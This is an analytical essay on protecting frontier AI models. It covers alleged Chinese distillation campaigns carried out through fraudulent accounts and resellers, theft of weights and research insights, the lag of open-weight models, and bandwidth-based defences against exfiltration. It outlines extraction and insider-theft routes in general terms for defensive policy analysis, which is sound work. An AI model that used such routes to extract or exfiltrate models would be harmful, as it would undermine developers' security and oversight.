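On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege in a joint advisory that the companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

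CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the advisory's allegation that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. MiniMax allegedly switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", resellers that make the requests hard to trace.

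The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They think the government was probably aware of the campaigns, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* distinguishes being aware of them from directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

American developers had already made similar accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims, but it can see its own traffic.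 The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so limits on each account would do little to stop such a campaign.

### What distillation copies

A company cannot steal a whole model through distillation. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation lets a company speed up or skip some stages of development, mostly by producing training data. The company still needs its own pretrained model and chips. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

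Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs, which gives some idea of how much ability carries over. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

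Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power. That is a large saving, but Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other work, and strong reasoning usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning in addition to distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cautions that outsiders can't easily measure the gain from any one campaign, and that the original model's safeguards don't necessarily carry over to the copy.

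Distillation only works if the copier can query the model. If a developer restricts a dangerous model to its own staff, a company in Beijing cannot open an account and query it, but a spy could still steal the weights. A thief with the weights could also distil the model without risking an account ban, and could see all of its hidden reasoning.

An intruder who can question an internal model is a harder problem. At the earlier example's limit of 100 kilobits per second, copying the full weights of a one-trillion-parameter model would take five years, but four billion tokens of text, about 16 gigabytes, could leave in 15 days. Besides slowing the traffic, a developer therefore has to check the text that leaves and control who can question the model. The SL5 draft suggests deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before the output leaves, which would help because distillers especially want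 that reasoning.

The advisory recommends that developers quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distilling. If this works, rivals will have more reason to steal weights, as Anthropic predicts in its risk report. Toner likewise warns against focusing so much on distillation that other threats get less attention.

### Research know-how

A rival can also learn how to build a strong model. The algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect include methods for pretraining a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently. A single insight may exist in code, internal documents, chat messages and several researchers' memories, so a developer cannot protect it by securing one place.

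Some of the most valuable insights are very short. Participants in RAND's workshop said the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The study lists 44 ways to get insights and 38 ways to get weights. Its experts rated recruiting people and exploiting careless staff as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. These ratings are rough because RAND converted yes-or-no answers from only 20 participants to a five-point scale.

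RAND's five security levels for insights cover the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which gets stricter at each level so that fewer people know a whole method and fewer machines hold it. The third level adds formal data classification, an insider-threat programme and a divided network. A developer also has to protect the weights to a suitable level, partly because weights reveal some of the methods behind them. But the two levels can differ. A company might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

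Stolen insights can be worth more than a stolen model in the long run, because a rival can use them in every model it trains. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, seven months of unpublished insights would make a rival's computing power about 1.8 times as effective. If distillation tripled that effectiveness and the two gains multiplied, a tenfold disadvantage in computing would shrink to about 1.9-fold, even if the weights stayed secure. The gains probably overlap, so the disadvantage would shrink by less than this.

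Training data can leak as well. Toner reports that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

A rival using any of these routes still has work to do. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, on top of the time spent finding out what works. Academics needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. By contrast, a state with stolen weights and enough chips could run the model within days.

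### How far behind the followers are

If rivals will soon have equally good models anyway, protecting the weights helps only until they do. Open-weight models offer a way to measure how long that takes, because anyone can test them.

| Who measured | What they compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
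| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Cyber ability, two models from 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models seem to have gained ground. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drive Anthropic's growth.

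Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. The forum post *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. For example, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as a rival to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. But ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that British and American government testers found it scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. The leading American models managed to run code of their choice on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

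The measured gap between leading developers and their followers already reflects whatever the followers have gained from distillation, published papers and hiring. They have used those routes for years and are still several months behind. Stealing a model's weights would remove the rest of the gap for that model, which is a good answer to the objection that guarding weights blocks only one of several routes.

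### When a few months matter

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January, uses it internally for two months and releases it on 1 March. If an open-weight model matches it six and a half months later, anyone can download the same abilities in mid-September. A state that steals the weights on 1 January has them eight and a half months before it could get an equal model for free. (If the state has better models than the open ones, the theft gains it less.)

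The delay also recurs with each new model. If the developer secures every model, the state stays eight and a half months behind. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, the state's models could complete tasks only about a fifth as long as the developer's.

Defenders can use that time to fix software. AISI describes the gap as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and the software's makers can fix 120 a month. They would finish in a little over eight months, just before the open model arrived. If a state stole the weights after two months, 760 flaws would still be unfixed.

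The fixes also have to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Some factories and hospitals run equipment that nobody can update, so a few extra months help them little.

Some dangers take years to prepare for. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an eight-month delay would not be enough time to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. Once an open model had the same ability, nobody could withdraw it. Protecting the first developer's weights would delay the danger, but preventing it would also require developers who catch up not to publish theirs.

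Negotiation may need more time than a lead of several months provides. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not reach an agreement with the Soviet Union on controlling it. Several months might be enough to agree on smaller steps, such as a way to report accidents, if both governments already wanted them.

### If AI speeds up the research

Once AI does much of the research, frontier companies could get further ahead even if their advantage in chips stayed the same, because, as Epoch AI notes, they can run more copies of the best models to improve their next ones.

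Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of its rival, measured in work at today's pace, when it trains a model that doubles the speed of its research. The rival continues at the old speed and reaches the same point seven months later. By then the developer has made another 14 months of progress, so its lead has doubled.

Suppose the rival steals that first model on the day the developer finishes it, and so catches up immediately. If the rival has fewer chips and can only speed up its research by 50%, it will be three and a half months behind after seven months, instead of 14 months behind. A single theft at this stage would therefore reduce the developer's lead far more than the same theft today.

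This case is still hypothetical. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-run research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and the rival might develop a similar model without stealing one. But a developer would most want to have protected the model that starts the speed-up in research, and may not recognise that model until training has finished.

### If no defence can stop a leading state

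Some of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study doubted that any system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Others thought SL3 was enough. On either view, money spent on SL5 would be wasted, because SL5 would either fail or be unnecessary.

The pessimism is reasonable because a model that earns money has to be in constant use, so people and programs must work near the weights every day. A leading state can also try many methods, including some that never appear in a public study.

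One reply is that imperfect security can still be useful, because it makes theft slower, more expensive and easier to discover. Delay is the easiest of these to test. In the earlier example, the stolen model keeps its advantage over free ones for eight and a half months. Suppose a thief rounds each weight of a one-trillion-parameter model to half a byte and starts copying the model on the day training ends.

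| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model | Time left before an open model matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 5 days | 8.3 months |
| 1 megabit per second | 6–7 weeks | 7 months |
| 200 kilobits per second | 7.6 months | Under 1 month |
| 100 kilobits per second | 15 months | None |

At the lowest speed, even if the developer never noticed the theft, the thief would end up with a model no better than one available for free. The two objections therefore weaken each other. A defence only has to hold for months if followers catch up quickly, and if they catch up slowly, it has to hold for longer but protects a bigger lead. This delay is lost if the thief finds a way around the limit, for example by bribing someone to carry a drive out of the building.

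Making theft take more resources works by forcing a state to choose between targets. On RAND's figures, a service with a thousand suitable specialists could attempt ten standard operations at once, but only one top-priority operation. This limit would do little to protect a developer that was the state's first choice.

The risk of discovery seems a weak deterrent. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot of distillation in February 2026, yet the September advisory alleges that Moonshot went on to distil Fable 5, a later model. Just Security argues that companies caught distilling face no meaningful penalty, and proposes trade restrictions and sanctions. Discovery still helps the developer, who can then remove the intruder and warn others that a rival may have the model.

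A developer that can't tell which experts are right can still compare the costs. Suppose it gives a one-in-four chance that SL5 would achieve nothing, a one-in-four chance that SL3 would be enough, and a one-in-two chance that SL5 would cut the risk of theft from 60% to 20%. On average, SL5 would then reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. Using the earlier invented figures of $90 billion for the harm from a theft and $900 million for extra building costs, that reduction is worth $18 billion, or 20 times the extra building costs. Slower research would add to the costs, and a developer that was 95% sure of the pessimists' view would expect a much smaller benefit.

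The reply is least convincing for a model that could cause a catastrophe if a thief got even one copy, however late. Partial protection could even make a catastrophe more likely if a company believes it will stop states from stealing the weights, and so trains a model it would not otherwise have trained.
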